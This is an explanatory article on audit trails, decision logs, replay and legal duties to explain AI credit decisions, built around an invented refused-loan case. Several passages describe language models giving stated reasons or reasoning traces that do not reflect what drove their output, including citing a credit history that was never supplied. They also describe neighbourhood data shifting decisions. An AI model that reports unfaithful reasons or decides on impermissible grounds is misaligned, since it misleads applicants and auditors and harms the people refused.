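# Audit trails and documentation for AI decisions, and why it is hard to trace which inputs influenced an output

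## What an audit of a single AI decision asks

An audit of an AI decision is a review, after the fact, of a single action by an automated system, such as declining a loan or closing a complaint. The auditor may be a colleague from the compliance department or an official from a regulator, and works mostly from the records the organisation kept. A decision log is the stored record of one run of a system: its inputs, model version, settings, output and time. An audit trail is a chronological record, protected against undetected changes, that links such logs to versions of the system and to the people who approved them. Organisations also keep documentation, which describes a model or system as a whole. Good records can show what happened, but it is much harder to determine what caused the decision.

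### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank's assistant, which runs on a language model, receives her application form, a credit report, passages that a search tool retrieved from the bank's lending policy, and a note by the caseworker who spoke with her. Her debt ratio, the share of her monthly income that goes to debt payments, is above 40%, and the credit report shows a missed payment in the past year. The policy allows the bank to refuse a loan when the ratio exceeds 40% but does not require it to. A single missed payment is only a reason to ask the applicant for an explanation. The caseworker's note mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, which under the policy has no bearing on credit. The assistant recommends refusal and gives the debt ratio as the reason. A loan officer accepts the recommendation, and the applicant complains.

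In summer 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None reported using generative AI, the family that includes language models, for that purpose, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). The banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Since then, banks have brought AI closer to loan decisions. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. An assistant that recommends refusing a loan would go only slightly further than these tools.

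### What the model does with the file

A language model produces an answer by continuing a text called its context, which contains everything supplied for that answer: the bank's standing instructions, the form, the report, the policy passages, the note and any earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. A traditional credit scorecard has a slot for the debt ratio with a fixed number of points attached, whereas a language model receives the ratio as a few tokens among thousands. Any of the other tokens, including the name of a neighbourhood, can shift the probability of a refusal.

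The calculation also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed before the bank used the model. The information stored in them is called parametric memory, and it is not in the applicant's file. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents that run on language models, describes an experiment in which a model named COVID-19 as a risk when it processed company earnings calls from 2019, which could not have supplied that information.

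There is a similar but less dramatic example in lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models real mortgage applications that contained no credit history, and asked for a decision with reasons from a standard list. One model, which its developers had adapted for finance, still gave credit history as a reason. It did so more often when the application included data for a neighbourhood with many minority residents. In Georgia, it gave this reason in 52.6% of refusals for majority-Black neighbourhoods and 45.9% for matched White ones, with the applicants' own finances unchanged. Nothing in the prompt connected a neighbourhood with credit trouble, so the connection presumably came from the model's weights. All four models were small, and a bank would more likely buy a larger one.

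Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, becomes part of the context and so feeds into the final answer. In the loan case, it might go through the debt ratio, the 40% threshold and the missed payment before concluding that the loan should be refused. The trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually influenced the output, even though it reads like a record of the decision. The same is true of the one-line reason the applicant received.

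The refusal involves two organisations. The provider supplies the language model, and the deployer, here the bank, uses it to make decisions. The provider usually holds the weights and may update the model, while the bank holds the applicant's file and its own policy. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot (2026) describes how, under European law, the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs.

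### Five questions for the auditor

An auditor who takes up the complaint can ask:

1. Which system ran, and on what inputs?
2. Can the auditor reproduce the result?
3. What made the difference?
4. Did the rules permit those grounds?
5. Who approved the system, and who answers for it?

Ren and colleagues give nearly the same list for a securities trade. Their auditor reconstructs what information the agent had, why it acted, who authorised the action and whether the same inputs would produce it again. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, takes the perspective of the person affected. Its *What goes into an explanation?* separates the data behind a decision from the reasons for it and from the people responsible for the system.

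**System and inputs.** A decision log can show which system ran and what inputs it received, provided that the bank wrote the log at the time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, work through a scenario much like the loan case, in which a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence store, treats this as a separate requirement from the ability to trace a conclusion back to its source documents.

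**Reproduction.** The auditor runs the same model version again on the logged inputs and settings, which is called replay. This requires that the version still be available. One matching result proves little, because language models often pick their tokens partly at random. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, frontier models were only 50 to 96 percent repeatable on identical inputs. If the loan assistant refuses in seven replays out of ten, the applicant learns that the same inputs can lead to a different decision, but not what caused her refusal.

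For some systems, the record alone is enough. *Brain API* (2026) presents a control layer for AI agents that ranks the candidate actions and takes the highest-ranked one that passes policy. An auditor can re-derive that choice from its stored record without running anything. The auditor can answer all six of the paper's audit questions from this record, but only two from an ordinary log of admissions and rejections. The score is a little flattering because the questions are the paper's own, but the mechanism is sound because its selection rule can be written in one line, which nobody can do for the step from the loan file to the word "refuse".

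An audit asks which inputs influenced the recommendation, meaning that changing them would have changed the result or its probability. The log shows every input the assistant received, but not which ones had this influence. To find out, the auditor needs a test, such as new runs with parts of the file altered. Ojewale and colleagues, who advocate audit trails, concede that they offer traceability "but not causal explanation".

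Whether the decision rested on **permitted grounds** depends on what caused it. If the debt ratio tipped the assistant towards refusal, the bank acted within its policy. If the missed payment did, the bank broke its own policy, and if the neighbourhood did, it may have broken the law too. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the grounds, the version of the policy in force that day and the relevant law. A record can supply the policy text, but applying it takes judgement, and even a perfect replay of the decision does not help much. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a conceptual analysis without experiments, observes that many logging systems capture enough to replay a decision but too little to evaluate whether the process was appropriate, for instance whether the right data was available. If the credit bureau had entered another person's missed payment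 on the applicant's report, every replay would reproduce the error.

**Approval and responsibility.** Approvals are easy to record because each has a name and a date. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to log them next to the technical events, together with any waivers and conditions. Who must answer for the refusal depends partly on law and contract, so the log can supply relevant facts but can't settle the question. A loan officer's logged click also shows only that somebody accepted the recommendation, not that the officer read the file. The ECB found that banks interpret "human in the loop" in different ways, and that in some cases the human's part was limited to explaining the credit decision to customers who asked.

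### One decision and the average

All five questions concern a single refusal, so they belong to a decision audit. Many audits of AI systems are instead system audits, which compare rates across a large number of cases, such as how often the system refuses members of each group or how often it gets them wrong. A bank needs both kinds, because the complaining applicant learns little about their own refusal from a pass in the system audit.

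Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two districts and the assistant refuses 200 in each. All 400 have a debt ratio above 40%. The refusal rate is 20% in both districts, each refusal has a permitted ground on file, and comparing error rates reveals no problem. Now suppose that for 20 of those refused in each district, the ratio alone would not have led to refusal. In the first district, the mention of their neighbourhood changed the recommendation, and in the second, a single missed payment did. The system still passes the audit because the totals match. If the applicant is one of the 20 in the first district, the bank has refused her because of where she lives, but the system audit counts her refusal as correct.

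*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes how a system could reach a required acceptance rate for women by drawing a number from one to ten for each and rejecting those who get nine or ten. The system would meet the required rate but have no grounds for rejecting any particular woman. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes equally accurate trained models that reach the same outcome while weighing the inputs differently or using different ones.

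Agarwal and colleagues found a version of this in real applications. They built 8,373 pairs in which the applicant's finances were identical and only the neighbourhood data differed. One of their models, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of approval rates would have found little to object to. But the reasons it gave differed. Among New York applications refused in both versions, the model gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the data came from a majority-Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the White match. It gave the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of the former and 7.7% of the latter. These stated reasons need not be what drove the refusals, but they do show that the neighbourhood data influenced what the applicant would have been told.

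Averages can also hide unstable decisions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumer finance complaints in the styles of different ages, education levels and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided on remedies. The share of complaints awarded money differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point, yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact that mattered, but the instability persisted among those that passed two independent checks. The amount of instability hidden by a good average will vary between systems. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending agreed about individuals considerably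 more than worst-case theory suggests.

An audit of a single decision can miss a disparity that shows up only across many decisions. Another model in the mortgage experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of New York applications when they carried the data of a majority-Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications when they carried the data of a White one. Any one of those refusals could have come with a plausible reason, such as a high debt ratio, and an auditor who had only that file would have seen no sign of the gap.

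## The legal duties to keep records and to give reasons

The refused applicant's complaint involves two legal duties. An organisation must keep records of what an AI system did, mainly for regulators and for its own use, and it must give reasons to the person affected. In European law, these duties appear in different provisions, are owed to different people and currently apply from different dates. A bank with thorough logs may well believe that it has met both, because both produce paperwork about the same decision.

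### What the logs must contain

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest obligations on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses that put a system in this class. Evaluating people's creditworthiness is one of them, so the loan assistant would very likely qualify. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

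- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- supporting the provider's monitoring of the system after release
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation

These purposes concern how a system behaves over time. Logs kept for them might show that errors rose after a model update. The purposes don't include explaining why the assistant recommended refusing one applicant, and Article 12 doesn't state that the log must hold her inputs. For most systems, the article lists no required fields.

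The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in camera footage of a crowd. For these systems, the Act gives its fullest list of log fields. The log must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use these fields to establish which image produced a match, when the system was used, and who confirmed the result, but not which features of the image the match depended on, such as the shape of the face or the lighting.

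Article 13, which covers the instructions that providers must give deployers, comes closer to requiring an explanation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such capabilities has nothing to describe. The article also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and a strict regulator could read that requirement broadly. But neither Article 13 nor the rules on technical documentation in Annex IV require anyone to work out which input changed the result of a particular decision.

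### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, in each case "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and may have to keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Banks that are deployers keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system's release. If no other rule extends the period for logs, a bank may have lawfully deleted the record of an applicant's case by the time she complains a year later, even though the technical documentation still exists.

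The words about control also matter for a system built on somebody else's language model. A bank that builds a loan assistant and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer under the Act, and the company behind the model is its supplier. The bank controls the prompts it sent and the answers it received, but it may have no access to what the supplier recorded on its own servers. Article 25 requires the two to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the bank needs to comply with the Act. This helps with the problem Piernot describes, where an organisation must explain a decision without holding the evidence, but the agreement only has to cover what the Act requires, which for logs is set out in Article 12.

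Regulators can demand access to the logs. Since the 2026 amendments, authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can also go through the market surveillance authority to request documents that organisations keep under the Act. The applicant has no access under these articles. Article 26(11) requires the bank only to tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her.

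### When the record-keeping duties start

None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The delay covers the Act's sections on classification, requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislature said in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that it postponed them because the technical standards and the national supervisory arrangements were late.

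If a bank puts its loan assistant into service before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also lists this deadline. Private lenders have no such final date, so whether their existing systems ever have to comply will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. Providers release new models often, and a bank that wanted to stay outside the Act would have a reason to argue that it does not.

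### A refused phone contract

The duty to give reasons is older, and part of it already applies. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

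The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court and invoked a trade secret. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had been weighted equally, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how the score was produced. That ruling became final, but the company gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, and CK had to sue again.

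The information that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The company's information therefore did not explain why she was refused the contract.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information. The court then sent a long series of questions to Luxembourg, including whether the company had to disclose "the influence of these parameters and input variables on the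 calculated rating", which is almost exactly what the auditor of the loan case wants to know.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated.

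The words "actually applied" matter most in CK's own case, where the Court held that if the real profiling result differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had communicated, the company must explain how it reached the real one. This comes close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful to the calculation actually used, although the judgment does not use the word "faithful".

The required depth of the explanation is less clear. In the provisional English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the decision used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the difference is considerable because a good log would satisfy only the first wording. The rest of the judgment supports the stricter reading, since a company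 could hardly explain the procedure it applied without explaining how it used the data.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for CK to be told to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court may prefer another approach.

A statement of this kind is a counterfactual claim, meaning that it describes what would have happened in a case that did not occur. Suppose the loan applicant's debt ratio was 43% and the bank tells her that the assistant would have recommended approval at 38%. The assistant was run only with the 43% figure, so even a complete log of the decision does not contain the result for 38%. With a points-based score, anyone who has the formula can calculate that result in a minute. With a language model, the bank has to change the figure in the file and rerun the same version of the assistant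 many times. The Court wanted something easier to understand than a formula, but the kind of statement it suggested takes more work to establish for a language model.

Such a statement can also be true but omit what the applicant most needs to know. If deleting the neighbourhood from the caseworker's note would also have led to approval, the sentence about the debt ratio is still correct, but she learns nothing about the neighbourhood. The judgment does not specify which variations a company has to test, so a company could report only the convenient ones. The suggestion also covers only personal data. If the search tool had retrieved an outdated passage of the bank's lending policy, varying her own data might not reveal this, though the general duty to explain the procedure presumably would cover it.

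The Court rejected the Austrian rule that people generally have no right of access when it would compromise a business secret. A company that considers the information protected must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. CK might therefore receive a short explanation while a judge sees the formula. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so people in her position have a right to a true explanation but may not be able to check it themselves.

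### Decisions that a person signs off

The GDPR right concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". In the loan case, an officer accepted the assistant's recommendation, so the bank could argue that a human decided. The Court had already limited this argument before it ruled on CK's case. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a German court asked about credit scores from the agency SCHUFA, which does not itself grant or refuse loans. The Court answered in December 2023 that producing the score is already an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is less certain how this applies to an assistant and an officer inside the same bank. If the officer accepts nearly every recommendation, the officer's involvement would not help the bank's argument much.

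Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human was involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision can demand that the deployer explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence where both would apply.

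The phrase "main elements" is vague. On a lenient reading, a bank could comply by saying that the assistant recommended refusal, an officer agreed, and the debt ratio was the main element, even if nobody had tested whether the ratio influenced the recommendation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a stricter reading. It maintains that the principles of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment carry over to Article 86, and that the explanation should therefore cover how the deployer used the information and reached the specific outcome. BEUC is a campaigning organisation and is arguing by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable because the Court derived its standard from the need to contest a decision, and a person who complains about a breach of the AI Act has the same need. BEUC also asked the EU for guidelines on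 the article, warning that the right could otherwise become a formality.

The AI Act does not make clear when a loan applicant can first use Article 86. The article is outside the sections that the 2026 amendment postponed, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's note, confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their dates. On the consolidated wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, that date is 2 August 2026, so the right formally already applies. But it depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that make a credit system high-risk apply only from December 2027. A loan applicant therefore probably cannot use Article 86 until then. The GDPR right does not depend on this classification and is available now.

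### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for turning down applicants long before language models existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer's application to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

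The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even when the applicant will not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even if the lender doesn't say how long would have been enough. An American applicant may therefore learn which factors mattered but not what change would have helped, which she would learn under the Luxembourg court's suggestion.

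The word "principal" implies that the lender can rank the factors by how much they contributed, and there are established ways to calculate this for conventional credit scores. A language model that picks reasons from a standard list has not done any such calculation. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one model gave credit history as a reason although the applications contained no credit history. A lender that copied this reason into its letter would have trouble arguing that it described a factor actually scored.

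The duty still applies as of December 2026, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has archived some of its guidance on it. The archived document, Circular 2023-03, told lenders that use AI that they could not simply tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. Lenders now have less current guidance, and perhaps less to fear from the agency, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circular only interpreted. A CFPB rule of April 2026 amended other parts of Regulation B but did not change this duty.

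Regulation B also requires lenders to keep records. For consumer credit, a lender generally has to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application and the statement of reasons for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's minimum for logs. The rule does not require a record of how much each item of information counted in the decision.

### If the logs were perfect

Suppose the bank has kept everything: each token of the context, the model version and settings, the reasoning trace, the recommendation, and the time the officer clicked "accept". Giving the applicant all of this would not satisfy the GDPR, because the Court of Justice ruled that a detailed description of every step does not count as an explanation. It would not satisfy American law either, which requires a statement of principal reasons.

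With a points-based scorecard, the bank could work out the reasons from the logs whenever somebody asked. The logged inputs and the formula give the points for each factor and the distance to the threshold, and the bank only has to put the result into plain words. With the loan assistant, the logs are only a starting point for rerunning the model with an altered file. Until the bank has done this, the sentence about the debt ratio is a guess, and the model itself may have written it.

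Reviewers could still use good logs to detect some false reasons, such as a refusal letter that cites a credit history the assistant never received. With a log of the actual profiling, the Austrian authority could have seen at once that the explanation given to CK did not match it. But logs would not help reviewers detect that a letter cites the debt ratio when the neighbourhood had decided the recommendation, because both were in the file.

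## Decision logs and the replay of a decision

The AI Act lists no fields for a credit system's log, so a bank that wants to be able to audit its loan assistant has to choose them itself. A practical test for each field is whether somebody could reconstruct the run without it. A log of the applicant's refusal that passes this test would hold the following:

| Field | In the loan case | What the auditor loses without it |
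|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Instructions, application form, credit report and caseworker's note, in the wording and order the model received | The ability to run the same case again |
| Retrieved passages and index version | The policy text on debt ratios, and the version of the search index it came from | Whether the assistant had the policy in force that day |
| Model identifier | A dated version, not a product name | Which model to rerun |
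| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | Whether chance played a part |
| Tool results | The credit bureau's reply, as it arrived | Whether an error came from the bureau or the model |
| Output | The full text, including the stated reason | Anything to compare a rerun with |
| Human override | What the officer saw and did, and when | Whether a person really decided |
| Approvals | Who approved this version and prompt template, and for what use | Who answers for the system |

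The bank's software builds the prompt from a template and the applicant's data, and may shorten a long credit report to make it fit. If the bank logs only the template's name and the applicant's form, the auditor may reconstruct a prompt that the model never received. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) lists less visible things that a rerun can depend on, including preprocessing steps, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the hardware.

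The retrieved passages are enough to rerun the model, but not to investigate the search. If the tool returned last year's lending policy, the auditor needs the index as it was at the time of the decision to find out whether it included this year's policy.

Many systems also apply fixed rules to a model's output, and the log should record those rules too. Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, which passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model scored it too low or the threshold was too high.

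Solozobov's schema for decision records gives the human override a separate group of fields, but Solozobov concedes that such a record can't distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one. Timestamps help a little, because they can show that an officer accepted the recommendation four seconds after opening the file, which is too soon to have read it.

### Approvals in the same record

Ojewale and colleagues propose a three-layer architecture for audit trails, with layers called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters sit inside the tools that engineers already use. When somebody fine-tunes a model, evaluates it, deploys it or changes its prompt template, an emitter writes an event with the time, the actor, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

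People also write events. An approval authorises something, such as a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the standard controls, within a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each of these events records its owner, a rationale, the identifiers it applies to and any conditions.

The store layer appends all events to one chronological record and links them so that later edits can be detected. In the use layer, auditors check those links, filter the events by model or deployment, compare versions and export what they need.

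Suppose the bank's risk committee approved the loan assistant with prompt template 14 on 3 March. An engineer switched to template 15 on 9 March, and the assistant processed the application on 10 March. By filtering by deployment, the auditor can see these events together and notice that no approval covers template 15. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest stricter versions of the scheme for high-risk uses, which would require an approval event before a deployment event.

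Their evidence that this works is a small open-source Python library, which shows that engineers can add such logging with little effort. They leave to future studies whether auditors reach better conclusions with it. The framework is also better suited to recording the history of a system than a single decision. Its core fields identify the event, model, dataset and deployment, and everything about an individual case has to go into a free-form field named "details". For live requests, the library stores hashes (short fingerprints) of the request and response, the response time, and an optional short preview. An auditor could not rerun the applicant's case from these records alone.

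Their concession about causal explanation also applies to the example, where the list shows that template 15 came before the refusal but not that it caused it. Ojewale and colleagues leave causation to "contextual interpretation and organizational judgment". That understates what the bank could do with good logs, because it could run the same application under both templates.

### Three records and one edit

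To make edits visible, the store layer uses a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it. Using the common hash function SHA-256, the rule is:

fingerprint of record 2 = SHA-256(fingerprint of record 1, followed by record 2)

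The first record has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues' library starts from the fixed word "GENESIS".

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Each letter counts as its position in the alphabet, and a record's total is the sum of its letters. To get the new fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by three, add the record's total, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. After the complaint, somebody at the bank changes the second record to make it look as if the model never received the caseworker's note, which mentions the neighbourhood.

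| Record | Letter total | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy loaded | 121 | 421 | 421 |
| note included, edited to "note excluded" | 126, now 132 | 389 | 395 |
| loan refused | 120 | 287 | 305 |

For the original second record, 3 × 421 + 126 = 1,389, which gives 389. For the edited record, 3 × 421 + 132 = 1,395, which gives 395, so the auditor finds a mismatch with the stored value. The forger could replace 389 with 395, but then the third record would no longer match, because 3 × 395 + 120 = 1,305 gives 305 and the file has 287. To hide the edit, the forger would have to rewrite every later fingerprint too.

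The toy version is easy to cheat because you can replace a record with any other that has the same letter total. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. But whatever the hash function, a person who controls the whole file can recalculate the chain from the edit onwards. The forged chain then passes verification, and only somebody who kept the old final fingerprint, 287, can detect the edit.

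### What an unbroken chain leaves open

Someone outside the bank should hold the log's latest fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks require trust in Amazon and so fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The bank is a party to the applicant's dispute and also runs the log. Depositing the latest fingerprint with an outside timestamping service every day would largely solve this, at least for records older than a day.

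Another weakness of a plain chain is that it does not reveal losses at its end. The toy chain above still verifies without its third record, because the links between the first two are intact. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but this is not true of the newest entries in a plain chain.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) showed that a log can lose records by accident and still pass verification. The experiments used a system that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions and logs each decision. When the database was set to confirm writes before the data were safely on disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that had already reached the programs asking for them. Each of the five runs lost at least one record, yet every chain still passed verification.

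Shaw tested a remedy that saves the record first and gives no answer if saving fails. In 70 runs with deliberately induced faults and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had a record. The method limits speed, but on a laptop one customer could still get a median of 58.5 decisions per second, or about five million a day, which is plenty for loans. It also records decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so a logged refusal does not prove that anyone received it.

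An intact chain does not show that its entries were true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a fingerprint deposited outside the organisation can support a claim that a record existed and has not changed, but does not automatically prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is correct. If the bank's software logs the prompt before a filter removes the caseworker's note, the chain will preserve a false record of what the model received.

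The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore treats completeness as separate from integrity and recommends comparing a log with a record that the system doesn't write. The bank could match its decision logs against the refusal letters in its mailing system, in both directions, and a letter with no matching log would show a gap in the logs.

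The same reasoning applies to approvals. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, an AI agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching record. Under the firm's policy, nobody had approved the email. A log entry reading "officer accepted" is better evidence if it comes from a system that the assistant's software can't write to.

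### Rerunning the refusal

With a trustworthy log, the auditor can attempt a replay:

1. Check the chain and fetch the logged prompt, passages, tool results and settings.
2. Rebuild the context from these texts, without calling the search tool or the credit bureau again, because either might now return something different.
3. Load the same model version with the same settings and seed, on the same software and type of hardware if possible.
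4. Run the model and compare the result with the logged output, token by token.
5. If they differ, find out at which step the replay departed from the original before doubting the log.

The third step often fails because the model is no longer available. Providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system_fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice changes to the system. The bank should log this fingerprint, although it can only show that the system has changed and can't restore the old one. Once a provider retires a version, nobody else can run it unless the weights are public. A commercial model may well be retired while the bank is still required to keep the credit file. A bank that uses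 an open-weight model can avoid this by storing its own copy.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

Even with the right model and context, a replay can produce a different output from the original. One cause is deliberate randomness, controlled by a setting called the temperature. Above zero, the software draws each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. Reusing a logged seed can make these draws repeatable, if the serving software supports a seed for each request.

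The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers differed further after that.

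The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order of addition varies because a server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in the applicant's case therefore depends on how busy the server was. When the lab replaced these programs with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A common theory instead attributes the variation to thousands of processors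 working in parallel and finishing at unpredictable times, but when the lab repeated a single large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

Batches are the main cause, but apparently not the only one. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that on one type of graphics processor, even a request run alone gave varying answers under the default software. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which let a competing token overtake it.

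After such a flip, the texts usually diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers to the same requests with and without batching, and typically found hundreds of matching tokens before the first difference and almost none between the first difference and the second. This matters for a loan assistant that reasons at length before making a recommendation, because a flip at any token of the reasoning can change everything after it, including the recommendation.

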